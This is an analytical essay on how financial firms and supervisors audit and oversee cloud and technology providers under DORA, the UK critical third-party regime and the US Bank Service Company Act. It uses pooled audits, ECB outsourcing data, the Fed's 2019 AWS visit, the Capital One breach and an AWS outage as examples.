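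Much of what an outsider would want to know about these audits is secret. AWS says that only the participants and their regulators may see the results. AWS's and Google's accounts of the audits omit how many weaknesses the auditors found, how serious they were and whether the provider fixed them. The accounts include warm praise from the auditors, but this is weak evidence because the providers chose what to publish. Auditors have been more open about how they work. IIA Netherlands' *Pooled audits on cloud service providers* (2020) announced a two-part article on the experience of auditing two providers in 2018 and 2019.

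Audit findings don't have to be kept entirely secret. AWS News Feed's *Dutch government successfully completes privacy audit of AWS data protection practices* (2025) records that the Dutch government published its report on how AWS protects personal data. A privacy report may be easier to publish than a list of security weaknesses, which could help an attacker. That is a reason to withhold details until the provider has made repairs, but not to withhold the number of serious problems a pool found.

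### The burden on a provider with 100 customers

Girg and Bahnemann illustrate the savings with an example in which one bank's audit takes the provider 100 units of effort, 80 on questions that every bank would ask and 20 on questions specific to that bank. Two separate audits take 200 units. If the two banks pool the common part, they take 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 units.

The same assumptions apply to a provider with 100 customers that each audit it once a year. If *N* customers form pools of *k*, and *s* of the 100 units of effort per audit can be shared, the provider's total effort is *N*(100 − *s*) + (*N*/*k*)*s*.

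| Arrangement | Common work | Individual work | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate audits | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Four pools of 25 | 320 | 2,000 | 2,320 |
| One pool of 100 | 80 | 2,000 | 2,080 |

Pools of 25 cut the provider's work by about 77%. If a unit is one day of an employee's time and employees work 220 days a year, the provider needs 10 or 11 people to deal with auditors instead of about 45. It also hosts a major audit about once a quarter instead of twice a week. Merging the four pools into one would save only another 240 units, because nearly all the remaining work is answering individual questions.

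The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much of the work the banks can share. If they could share only half, four pools would take 5,200 units of the provider's effort, 48% less than separate audits. The length of the pooled audit matters less. If the common part took three times as much effort because the pool was more thorough, the total would be 2,960 units, still 70% less than separate audits.

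Each bank also does less work. If the 25 members divided the common work evenly, a bank's own effort would fall from 100 units to 23.2, not counting the time spent reaching agreement with the other members. The German insurers found their joint audit efficient but said that planning and coordination took substantial effort.

### What pooling can lose

The CCAG was designed to test only the provider's side of shared responsibility, which cloud companies call security *of* the cloud, and not the customer's own settings. If a bank accidentally let a contractor's account change payment instructions, the provider's controls could all be working properly and the pooled audit would find nothing wrong. Leaving out the customer's settings is reasonable, since the bank can check them without visiting anyone, but its board might see a clean report on the cloud company and assume that it covers the whole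 payment system. The pool's scope can also leave out a service or region that few members use. A bank that relies on one has to examine it itself, which is what the 20 individual units are for.

Pooling also reduces the number of independent checks on the provider. Suppose any one bank's audit has a 10% chance of finding a well-hidden flaw. If 25 banks audited separately and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A single pooled audit would have to be extremely thorough to match that. But the separate audits would be far from independent, because the auditors would ask similar questions and see much the same evidence. A pool can also bring together specialists that no single member employs. Still, the calculation is a reason to prefer several pools to one. If each pooled audit had a 50% chance of finding the flaw, four independent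 ones would find it about 94% of the time, and in the example above they cost the provider only 240 units more than a single pool.

Pools may also repeat the work behind the provider's certificates. The CCAG uses the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of controls, and AWS already holds a certificate based on it. The German insurers used a government catalogue called C5, which is also part of AWS's existing compliance programme. These pools usefully add fresh samples and auditors who answer to the customers, but both the certifier and the pool could miss a risk that isn't in the catalogue.

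It is harder to judge how candid banks and providers are in pooled audits, because the findings are secret and nobody outside the pools can tell how often either side holds back. Members of a pool compete with one another, and a bank's questions may reveal what it plans to move to the cloud or where it has had trouble. It might therefore save its most worrying question for a private meeting with the provider, and the other members would never hear the answer. The provider also has reason to be cautious, since a weakness it admits to a pool becomes known to dozens of audit departments instead of one, and some of those banks may be negotiating with its rivals. The confidentiality agreements reduce this risk but don't remove it.

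In both the CCAG and the insurers' pool, the provider checks the report's facts before the auditors finalise it. This catches mistakes, but it also lets the provider argue for softer wording. CCAG participants have some protection because they can compare the final text with the evidence. A bank that still finds the report too softly worded can use its individual audit right, unless it gave up that right when it agreed to rely on the provider's certificates.

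## Concentration risk and direct supervision of critical providers

A pooled audit can show 25 banks that their cloud company's controls work, but all 25 still depend on that company. Concentration risk is the danger that many firms will fail together because they depend on the same few providers. It remains even if every bank has a good contract and every audit report is clean.

A single bank can also depend too heavily on one company. If the bank in the payment example keeps its payments, fraud checks and customer records with the same cloud company, one outage stops all three. DORA requires a firm to consider, before it signs a contract for a critical function, whether the provider would be hard to replace and how much the firm already relies on it. A bank that finds the risk too high can keep a second provider on standby or move some of its work elsewhere.

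The risk to the financial system depends on how many firms would stop at once and whether the others could cover for them. Dividing one bank's work among several providers doesn't necessarily reduce that risk. If every bank in a country divided its work between the same two cloud companies, each bank would depend less on either company, but an outage at either would disrupt every bank.

### Twenty banks with a 1% chance of an outage

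Suppose each of twenty banks has a 1% chance of a payment outage on any given day. Real outages are much rarer, but 1% keeps the arithmetic simple. If each bank has its own provider and the outages are independent, an average of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 banks are out each day, or 20 bank outages every 100 days. The average is the same if all twenty banks use one provider that has a 1% chance of failing each day. With separate providers, the outages fall on about 18 of the 100 days and nearly always affect one or two banks at a time, while with a shared provider all twenty banks are out at once, on average one day in 100.

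| Arrangement | Average number of banks out | Chance that at least one is out | Chance that all 20 are out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate providers | 0.2 | 18.2% | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |
| Four providers with five banks each | 0.2 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One provider | 0.2 | 1% | 1% |

The figures for separate providers are too optimistic. Such companies may draw electricity from the same grid or install the same faulty update, so their failures are not independent. Some may also rely on the same supplier. If twenty software companies each serve one bank but all rent servers from the same cloud company, the banks share a single provider without knowing it.

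Twenty outages on one day usually do more harm than twenty outages on different days. When one bank is down, the other nineteen can wait a day for the money it owes them, and its customers can often pay with a card from another bank. Customers lose that option when all twenty are down. Suppose, for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the number of banks affected, so that twenty banks failing together do 400 times as much harm as one. If one bank's outage counts as one unit, the expected harm per day is 4 units with a single provider and about 0.24 units with separate ones. The shared provider would have to be about 17 times as reliable to make up the difference, which is a demanding standard but a plausible one, since a large cloud company may run a data centre much better than a small bank would.

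### Why one bank's audit right doesn't help

A bank faces the same 1% risk whichever arrangement the other banks choose, so it has little reason to avoid the most popular provider. It may sensibly pick that provider because the provider has the best record and many engineers already know its systems.

The bank's audit right also gives it little information about the shared risk, because the right covers only the service the bank buys. An auditor can ask how quickly the provider would restore this bank's payments, but not which other banks run payments on the same equipment. If the audit leads the provider to repair a weakness, outages become less likely for everyone, but an outage would still hit all the banks on the same day. A bank that leaves the provider altogether pays the full cost of moving, while the other nineteen remain as dependent as before.

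A supervisor can look across all the banks it licenses, but under the contractual method it has to work through each bank's clause, and banks in other countries answer to other supervisors. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few cloud companies and other critical providers could increase the risks to financial stability unless authorities oversaw those companies more directly. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) traces the British regime to this conclusion.

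The UK and the EU have both responded by having a public authority designate certain providers as critical. Supervisors then have statutory powers over the provider itself, whatever the terms of its customers' contracts.

### How DORA identifies critical providers

In the EU, the three European Supervisory Authorities make the decision: the EBA for banking, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets. Their evidence comes mainly from the registers of technology contracts that every financial firm under DORA must keep and report to its national supervisor. The national supervisors pass these registers on to the three authorities. The combined registers show how many firms use a provider and how many rely on it for a critical function. They also cover subcontractors behind critical services, so they can reveal that apparently separate suppliers all run on the same cloud.

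The authorities then assess each company against criteria in four areas, which the European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) sets out:

- how badly a large failure at the company would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services
- how important the firms that rely on it are to the financial system
- how far those firms rely on it for critical or important functions
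- how hard it would be to replace.

The authorities first apply six numerical criteria to the registers, then five qualitative ones to the companies that remain. A company with very large sales to banks could therefore escape designation if its product were easy to replace or supported nothing important, while a much smaller company that processed payments for most of the large banks might be designated.

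The framework excludes some companies no matter how critical they are. They include financial firms that sell technology to other financial firms, companies that serve only their own corporate group, providers that operate in one member state and serve only firms active there, and payment networks such as SWIFT, which central banks already oversee.

A company that the authorities consider critical has six weeks to respond before they decide whether to list it. They revise the list every year. A company that isn't on it can apply to join. Applying costs €50,000 and takes up to six months, according to EBA's *DORA oversight*.

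The authorities published their first list, of nineteen companies, on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes their services as ranging from core infrastructure to business and data services. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as the data company Bloomberg, the telecoms operators Orange and Deutsche Telekom, and the consultancy Accenture.

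### The lead overseer and its examiners

The lead overseer for each critical provider is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the largest share of the assets of the firms using that provider. If a cloud company's customers were banks with €20 trillion of assets, insurers with €6 trillion and investment firms with €1 trillion, the EBA would lead. The rule favours the EBA, which became lead overseer for all nineteen companies, because banks have such large balance sheets. The choice of lead overseer makes less difference because the three authorities have pooled their staff in one team under a joint director.

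A joint examination team does the daily work of supervising each provider. It combines staff from the European authorities with staff from the national supervisors of the provider's customers. Cybersecurity authorities and an authority from the provider's home member state may join voluntarily. Members must know about technology and operational risk. An examiner who has seen a French bank struggle with a cloud service can therefore raise the problem directly with the cloud company, alongside colleagues from other countries who have seen the same thing.

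Every year the overseers assess the risks at each provider and write a work plan for it. They meet with the provider regularly and collect documents such as its technology budget and security test results. If something unexpected happens, they can ask for information through a simple request or a formal decision. A provider does not have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. A request by formal decision is compulsory and can cover contracts, security audits, incident reports and details of subcontractors. A late or incomplete reply to a formal decision can lead to financial penalties.

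A general investigation goes further, allowing examiners to study any records or data relevant to their task, summon the provider's representatives to explain them, and ask for records of telephone and data traffic. They can also interview anyone else who agrees to talk. An investigation may concern one company or a risk common to several, such as all the large cloud companies depending on the same supplier of network equipment.

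Article 38 of the European Union's regulation also lets examiners take copies of records, data and other material. They have to show only that a document is relevant to the investigation, whereas a bank's auditors have to show that it is critical to the provider's operations.

Inspections are the most intrusive method. Examiners can enter any of the provider's business premises and seal rooms, books or records for as long as the inspection requires. They can examine every relevant system that is used for or contributes to services for financial firms. The lead overseer normally gives reasonable notice, but can arrive without it in an emergency or if notice would defeat the purpose of the inspection. The examiners let the provider check their factual findings before finishing the report, as the customers do in a pooled audit.

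### Inspections outside the EU

Many critical providers are American, and the engineers who could answer an examiner's hardest questions may work in the United States. DORA requires a critical provider from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary inside it. The authorities expect the subsidiary to have managers who can commit the company, enough technical capacity to retrieve the information examiners ask for, and office space for the examiners.

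If the lead overseer cannot achieve its aims through the subsidiary or at premises in the EU, it may inspect a site abroad, but only if the inspection is necessary and relates directly to services for financial firms in the EU. The provider must also consent, and the foreign authority must have received official notice and raised no objection.

Examiners also have fewer powers abroad. They may enter premises, examine and copy records, and interview people who consent, but they may not seal rooms, summon the provider's representatives, or request telephone and data traffic records. If the provider or the foreign authority refuses, the lead overseer must work from the facts and documents it already has, explain what it could not do, and take the gap into account in its recommendations.

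The need for consent is a serious weakness. A provider with something to hide in an American data centre can decline the visit, and the overseer probably could not penalise it for a refusal the law allows. The overseer can still demand documents through the European subsidiary and penalise a failure to supply them. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported in January that supervisors' control over cloud companies could be limited even though the list included some EU subsidiaries.

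### Recommendations, penalties and pressure through the banks

The lead overseer has three months after an investigation or inspection to adopt recommendations. These might cover the provider's process for installing security updates, or contract terms that could create a single point of failure. The overseer can also recommend against hiring a particular subcontractor outside the EU for critical work if the arrangement would pose a clear and serious risk to financial stability. Before a recommendation is adopted, the provider has 30 days to show how it would affect customers outside finance, such as hospitals or shops.

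Recommendations are not binding. The provider has 60 days to say whether it will follow one. If it agrees, it submits a plan, with perhaps three to six months for simple repairs and up to two years for complicated ones. If it declines, it must explain why. If the provider doesn't reply or its explanation is inadequate, the overseer publishes its name and the nature of its non-compliance.

The overseer can impose a financial penalty on a provider that withholds formally demanded information, obstructs an investigation or inspection, or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. These rules do not penalize a provider that cooperates and reports fully but declines to fix its weaknesses. After at least 30 days' notice, the penalty accumulates daily for up to six months, at up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion,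 the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million in total.

In that case, national supervisors act through the banks. They tell the banks about the risks behind the recommendation and check how the banks are dealing with those risks. As a last resort, a supervisor can require a bank to stop using the provider's service until the provider has dealt with the risk, or to end the contract. Supervisors can do the same when a provider opposes an inspection. A bank may therefore lose a service because its provider refused to cooperate, even though the bank did nothing wrong and could not have known what the examiners would find.

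The threat is weaker in practice than on paper, because ordering twenty banks to leave their shared provider at once could cause the outage supervisors want to prevent, and the provider knows this. Supervisors could more easily stop the banks from moving new work to the provider. This is probably the more useful form of the power, since it would cost the provider future sales without interrupting payments.

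The lead overseer covers its full costs by charging critical providers fees based on their turnover, so taxpayers and small technology companies do not have to pay for inspections of companies like Amazon.

### What the first year produced

Supervisors had no critical providers to oversee until November 2025, so the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) mostly describes preparation. The authorities collected the registers, designated nineteen providers, opened formal contact with them, drafted oversight plans for 2026 and began setting up the examination teams. The first fees were due in 2026.

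In January 2026 the authorities signed an agreement with the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority to cooperate in overseeing critical providers. They sign such agreements only after finding the other side's confidentiality rules equivalent to the EU's. The largest cloud companies serve banks in both the EU and the UK, so cooperation could at least spare them from answering the same question twice.

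DORA has also produced the first EU-wide count of serious technology failures in finance. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. Almost a third began with failures at third parties, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). These figures are a reason to examine providers, but they don't yet show that examining them works.

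Outsiders will find it hard to judge the results. Recommendations are confidential, and the public normally learns of one only if the provider refuses it without a good reason. The overseer must also disclose penalties, unless disclosure would seriously endanger financial markets or do disproportionate damage. If a provider accepts the recommendations and fixes dangerous faults, the public record will look the same as if the examiners had found nothing. After a year, the firmest conclusion is that Europe has a list of the companies its financial system depends on and a staff with legal powers to examine them.

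### The American route

The United States gave its bank examiners legal authority over outside companies much earlier, in a 1962 law now called the Bank Service Company Act. At that time, several banks might jointly own a company that processed their cheques on an early computer. The Act covers such companies as well as independent contractors. When a bank outsources services such as bookkeeping or preparing statements, the federal banking agencies may regulate and examine that work "to the same extent as if" the bank were doing it on its own premises.

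In the payment example, the examiner could still inspect the system after it moved from the bank's machine room to the cloud company's, even if the contract had no audit clause and nobody had designated the cloud company. The bank must notify its agency within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

This solves the problem of access more simply than DORA does, but the Act was not written with concentration in mind. An agency's power over a company depends on the service the company performs for a bank, not on how many banks it serves. The Act doesn't require the agencies to identify the companies the whole system depends on, so that is left to them when they decide whom to examine.

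The Act's wording is also dated. The services it lists are mostly clerical, and the list ends with a general reference to bookkeeping, accounting, statistical "or similar functions". Processing payments in the cloud fits easily enough, but a company that rents out bare computing power, or licenses software that the bank runs itself, could argue that it performs no such function. The Act also leaves gaps between kinds of lender. Congress gave the credit union regulator a comparable power in 1998 but let it expire at the end of 2001.

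### The British regime

The UK adopted designation in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which calls critical providers "critical third parties". HM Treasury can designate a company if a failure there could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury generally acts on the advice of the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA, but the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* notes that the Treasury can designate a company without their recommendation. A government minister is therefore responsible for a choice that specialised authorities make in the EU.

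The detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no company until 13 July 2026, when the Treasury's first four designations took effect. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* lists the four as the British or European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that sell cloud and other technology services. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine. BlackRock is better known as an investment manager, but it also supplies other institutions with technology for managing their investments. The government expects the number of designations to remain small.

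Once designated, a company must identify and manage the risks to the services that the financial system relies on. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, from Compare the Cloud, lists the requirements that supervisors can impose, including self-assessments, tests of how the company would cope with severe disruption, and reviews by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The company must also report serious incidents in stages to supervisors and to the firms affected. This reporting helps during a shared outage, when banks relying only on their contracts would each have to find out from the provider what had gone wrong.

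British supervisors can impose binding rules and directions on critical providers, whereas the European lead overseer can only make recommendations. If a provider disobeys, the British supervisors can publicly censure it and restrict or forbid its services to UK financial firms, but they cannot fine it. As in the EU, the strongest measure would also hurt the banks that depend on the provider.

Supervisors oversee only the services that matter to the financial system, so designating Amazon's cloud subsidiary gives them no say over the rest of Amazon.

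It is still unclear how the costs will be divided. In November 2026 the three supervisors asked for views on how to charge for their oversight, with replies due by 19 January 2027. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) also mentions the 62 responses to the consultation on the original rules. Providers had wanted to limit the cost of compliance, while their financial customers wanted more accountability and information from providers.

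### AI developers and designation

As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although officials and politicians had raised the possibility in both.

Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury has acted only on the cloud part of this recommendation. The committee has reason for concern about AI, because a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rated as highly material (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That figure doesn't show how many of the systems depend on the same developer,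 which the Treasury would need to know to decide on designation.

At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria of the EU's DORA in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight team, indicated that some AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) adds that there was no timetable and that officials announced no designation at the conference.

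Supervisors may already have some authority over frontier models. The European authorities designate corporate groups and can oversee any subsidiary that provides the relevant services. Google develops frontier models and sells them to businesses through its cloud platform. If an EU bank used one of these models for a critical function, the lead overseer could reasonably treat the model as part of the service it oversees. If a developer only sells its model through another company's cloud, examiners could inspect the cloud company and ask it about the developer as a subcontractor, but they would have no direct power over the developer.

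Under the European framework, even a designated developer would face questions only about its technology services to financial firms, not about services it sells to other customers. The EBA's examiners could ask what would happen to fraud checks if the developer's servers failed, or if a new version of the model started releasing suspicious payments. Like a bank using its audit right, they would have little access to the developer's other safety records.

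### Endorsement and entrenchment

Some critics worry that banks will take designation as a sign of quality. A cautious bank might prefer a cloud company with official examiners in its offices to one without them. The designated company would then win more business, become more critical and be even harder to replace. AI companies' interest in designation gives this worry some support. Few businesses volunteer to pay for their own inspection unless they expect to gain from it, and being listed with Amazon and Microsoft might reassure customers.

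The FCA says designation is "not the same as authorisation". To be authorised to operate, a bank must show that it meets certain standards. A critical provider is designated because its failure would be dangerous, regardless of how good its controls are. The British rules forbid a provider from suggesting that designation means the supervisors approve of it, or that its services are better than those of a company that hasn't been designated. Banks must still check the provider themselves, because they remain responsible for their own contracts.

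This answers the legal objection well enough, but purchasing departments do not always decide on legal grounds. A stronger argument is that designation is expensive, because the provider pays fees in the EU, will probably pay them in the UK, and has to keep staff available to answer examiners. A smaller rival has none of these costs and remains free to compete. If banks still choose the largest companies, the main reasons are likely to be price, features and the difficulty of switching, all of which predate the lists.

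The worry about entrenchment is harder to dismiss, because direct oversight does little to reduce concentration. In the example of the twenty banks, even if examiners halved the shared provider's chance of failure, a failure would still take down all twenty at once. Overseers can recommend contract terms that make it easier to leave a provider, and supervisors can press banks to test their exit plans. But neither the EU nor the UK regime caps the share of a country's banks that may run their payments on one cloud.

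## How far the financial rights have been used, and with what results

A bank can have an audit right in its contract and never use it, or send auditors every year without the provider changing anything. The best public data on how banks use these rights, and with what results, comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The data is fairly good on what contracts contain and patchy on how often banks audit, and it includes almost nothing on results.

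### Contracts that meet the guidelines

The ECB collected a yearly register of these banks' outsourcing contracts from 2022 until DORA's register replaced it in 2025. The 109 banks in the ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024) had 59,007 active contracts at the end of 2022, 29,022 of them for critical functions. The banks judged that 3,507 of the critical contracts, or 12%, did not comply with the EBA's outsourcing guidelines. A year later that share had fallen to 9.9%, according to the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025).

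The guidelines require full access and audit rights for critical functions, so a compliant contract should contain them. A non-compliant contract might contain them too, since it may have failed on another requirement, and the register doesn't record the reason. If the banks assessed themselves correctly, at least nine in ten critical contracts included these rights by the end of 2023.

There are two reasons to think the position with cloud companies was worse. The ECB warned that the banks' self-assessments might understate non-compliance. Also, only 10,427 of the critical contracts were with outside providers. Most of the others were with companies in the bank's own group, from which a bank can easily get an audit clause.

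The evidence for the United States consists of testimony rather than counts. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cloud Report*, published in February 2023, drew on interviews with people outside government. According to CIO Dive, the report found that American banks felt they had more difficulty obtaining audit rights from cloud companies than banks elsewhere did. One likely reason is that American examiners have statutory power over providers, so they had less need than European supervisors to make banks insist on an audit clause.

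The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) followed up that May with a steering group of officials and companies to work on the report's recommendations. In July 2024, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, still listed banks' ability to negotiate with cloud companies among the things to improve (*Cloud Outsourcing Issues and Considerations*, 2024).

### How often banks audit

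The ECB's 2024 analysis also counts unaudited contracts, but only among the 3,507 that banks had rated non-compliant. Nobody had audited 2,123 of these, about 60%, in the previous three years. Banks did much better at updating risk assessments, which is desk work, and had done so within three years for all but 741 of the contracts.

The 60% figure covers only non-compliant critical contracts, and the ECB published no audit figure for the 25,515 compliant ones. If banks had audited every compliant contract, 7% of all critical contracts would be unaudited, and if they had audited none, 95% would be. The rate among non-compliant contracts is a poor guide to the rate among compliant ones, since some may be non-compliant precisely because the provider refused an audit right. The analysis also does not distinguish a week in a data centre from an afternoon with the provider's documents.

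In the following year's data, compliance improved, but the ECB also reported an increase in contracts whose last audit was more than three years old. The accompanying chart again covers only non-compliant contracts, and as banks fix the easy cases, the remaining contracts are likely to be those with the least cooperative providers. That could explain the older audits, although a sceptic would also expect them if banks were improving their paperwork but not their auditing.

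In its July 2025 guide to cloud outsourcing, the ECB (2025) wrote that "most entities rely solely on the [cloud service provider's] statements and third-party certifications". EU law forbids banks to rely solely on these over time for critical functions. The ECB gave no sample or percentage, so its claim is an impression, though from an authority that inspects these banks.

AWS objected to the draft of this passage, which had also blamed providers for giving too little detail, in many cases, about their infrastructure and internal controls. The ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2025) records that AWS called this claim "unfounded" and pointed to its public documentation and SOC 2 report. AWS added that DORA lets even the lead overseer use certificates. But an overseer who doubts a certificate can demand the underlying documents or inspect the site, which weakens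 AWS's argument.

The ECB reworded its criticism of the providers as a hypothetical but kept its criticism of the banks. In several replies in the same feedback statement, it recommends replacing audits of the largest cloud companies with independent certification that supervisors confirm, which is hard to reconcile with the guide. An ECB speech in October 2024 was consistent with the guide. It warned that providers' certificates may be less well tested than banks hope, and compared banks' trust in them to investors' trust in credit rating agencies before 2008.

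The consultation suggests that banks don't audit more because many doubt they could make a cloud company cooperate. The European confederation of internal auditors asked the ECB how to get providers to support audits, and said that no single bank's audit department could solve the problem. The ECB answered that it was "unable to provide good practices for this aspect" and referred the auditors to DORA. AFME, which represents banks in Europe's capital markets, doubted that firms had the authority to force a provider into a joint audit. It also confirmed that a bank may not want the other members of a pooled audit to learn which cloud services it uses. Providers' audit charges seem to matter less. Irish banks said that many providers waive them, and feared that writing audit costs into contracts would encourage providers to start billing.

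### The Federal Reserve's visit to Amazon in 2019

Bank supervisors can also inspect outsourcing providers directly. American examiners have had the legal authority to do so since 1962, but the Risk.net article *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers* describes a 2019 visit to AWS as the first formal examination of a cloud company.

The visit took place in April, at an Amazon facility in Virginia. Nearly everything the public knows about it comes from people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose report other outlets summarised. The Federal Reserve's Richmond branch led the examination, according to American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*. The examiners concentrated on resilience and backup systems, in effect checking whether banks' data and services would survive a failure at Amazon.

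Business Insider (2019) relays a report that Amazon's staff were wary of the examiners and gave them limited access to internal data. The Daily Beast's *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia* gives the most specific account of the limits. The examiners could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops, accompanied by an Amazon employee, but could not take anything away.

These conditions can weaken an examination. Suppose an examiner reads the result of a backup test and finds the restart time suspiciously short. Without a copy, the examiner can't show it to a specialist in Washington, compare it with next year's result or prove later what it said. The chaperone can also see which pages the examiner spends the most time on. And if the company chooses what to load onto the laptop, the examiner may not know what is missing.

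After the visit, the Federal Reserve asked for more documents. Banking Dive reports that Amazon pushed back, demanding to know how the regulator would store and use the data, who would see it and for how long. These questions were reasonable, because files that explain how a cloud company protects its customers would also help an attacker, and each additional copy could be stolen. But a supervisor can answer such questions with rules on storage and access, and once it has done so, the questions don't justify withholding the documents. It is unclear from the reports whether Amazon eventually handed them over.

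Despite their statutory powers, the examiners seem to have got much less than a bank would normally give them. The clearest result of the visit was at the Federal Reserve itself, where Arthur Lindo, a senior official in the supervision division, later said it was hiring more staff to examine companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft on site. Because the Federal Reserve keeps examination findings confidential, outsiders can't tell whether Amazon changed anything.

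### What an audit could have found before the Capital One breach

Shortly before the visit, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, had copied the personal data of about 106 million people from storage that Capital One, a large American bank, rented from Amazon. As American Banker noted, the examiners who went to Amazon also supervised Capital One, and they apparently knew nothing about the theft. The bank didn't know either until July, when an outsider tipped it off.

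The weakness was mostly on the bank's side, so it would be unfair to say that the examination missed the breach. According to prosecutors, Thompson sent commands through a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured. The commands obtained temporary credentials for the firewall's account, which had permission to list and copy customers' files. Under shared responsibility, the bank was responsible for these settings, so even a month-long audit of Amazon would not have changed the firewall.

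Capital One could have found the problem without an audit right. Its staff could have looked up which accounts were able to read customer files and asked why a firewall was among them. They could also have found the commands in the bank's logs, where the evidence sat for nearly four months. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The bank's internal auditors had all the access they could want, but the regulator found that they had failed to identify numerous weaknesses in its cloud systems, and that the board had not acted effectively on some of the concerns they did raise.

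An audit of Amazon might have helped in one way. The Amazon service that issued the temporary credentials gave them to almost any request that appeared to come from the right server. Amazon introduced a stricter version in November 2019, four months after the breach became public. An auditor who knew cloud security well might have asked for one earlier. But that auditor would have had to question the design of the service, whereas most audits check whether a company follows its existing controls.

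### The October 2025 outage

The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 is a better test of provider audits, because the fault was Amazon's. According to Amazon, two automated processes that maintained the internet address of a database service in Virginia conflicted and left the address blank. Other Amazon services that depended on the database then failed. Customers of several British banks, including Lloyds and Halifax, had trouble using their accounts.

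The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group had finished an on-site audit of AWS only ten months before the failure. Its auditors were unlikely to find a fault that appears only when two programs run in a particular order, since Amazon's own engineers had not found it. But they could have asked which services would stop if the database stopped, and which services in Europe depended on systems in Virginia. A bank that knew the answers could have prepared a way to keep taking payments. The audit's findings are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the auditors asked these questions, or whether a bank received a warning and ignored it.

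### What changes after an inspection

Results are easier to see when supervisors inspect banks than when anyone inspects a provider. The ECB launched 163 on-site inspections of banks in 2025. Of these, 22 concerned information technology, up from 19 the year before. Inspections of all kinds, together with reviews of banks' internal risk models, produced almost 63% of the measures that the ECB told banks to take that year. Those measures are addressed to the bank, so they may not reach the cloud company.

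The inspectors found "considerable deficiencies" in how banks managed outsourced technology, as they had the year before. In the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025), operational and technology risk still have the worst average scores of any area the ECB assesses. These findings show that many banks still manage their providers badly, nearly twenty years after the first European guidelines on outsourcing. They don't prove that audit rights fail, since inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble.

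Losses are another possible measure, but they can change so much from one year to the next that even an excellent audit programme could have a very bad year. Failed or poor outsourced services cost the banks under ECB supervision €148 million in 2022, 360% more than the year before, according to Computing's *IT outsourcing costing Eurozone banks 'millions'*. That implies about €32 million in 2021. The ECB attributed the rise to a few large events at a few banks and did not regard it as a trend.

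A bank that finds a serious weakness at a provider may struggle to get it fixed, because its ultimate threat is to leave, and leaving is often hard. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another provider, up from 80% a year earlier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house.

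### Does an unused right do any good?

A sceptic can make a strong case from this record that the audit right is mainly a formality for the bank's lawyers. Banks mostly read certificates, the first American examiners at a cloud company left without copies, findings stay secret, and a large outage followed a large audit.

Defenders of the right reply that it works before anyone uses it. A provider that may have to admit auditors has a reason to keep its backup records in order, write down who may enter the server room, and answer a bank's questions fully enough to avoid a visit. Few audits would then be a sign of success. The Dutch central bank's dealings with Microsoft are the best evidence for this, since Microsoft changed its contract terms before anyone had carried out an inspection under them. AWS's long list of published controls is weaker evidence, because hospitals, governments and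 retailers want the same documents.

Most of the sceptic's facts are consistent with both views. Audits would be rare if the threat of them worked, and also if nobody cared. Outages would continue either way, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the right to audit. On present evidence, the defenders are probably right that demanding access improves contracts and documents, but they have not yet shown that it improves the controls themselves. The ECB's remark that most banks rely on certificates weakens their case, because a provider has little reason to fear a visit that it knows will almost never happen.

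Better data could resolve much of this uncertainty. The simplest improvement would be to publish the date of the last audit for every critical contract with an outside provider, along with who carried it out and whether they saw more than documents. The ECB's old register already recorded the date.

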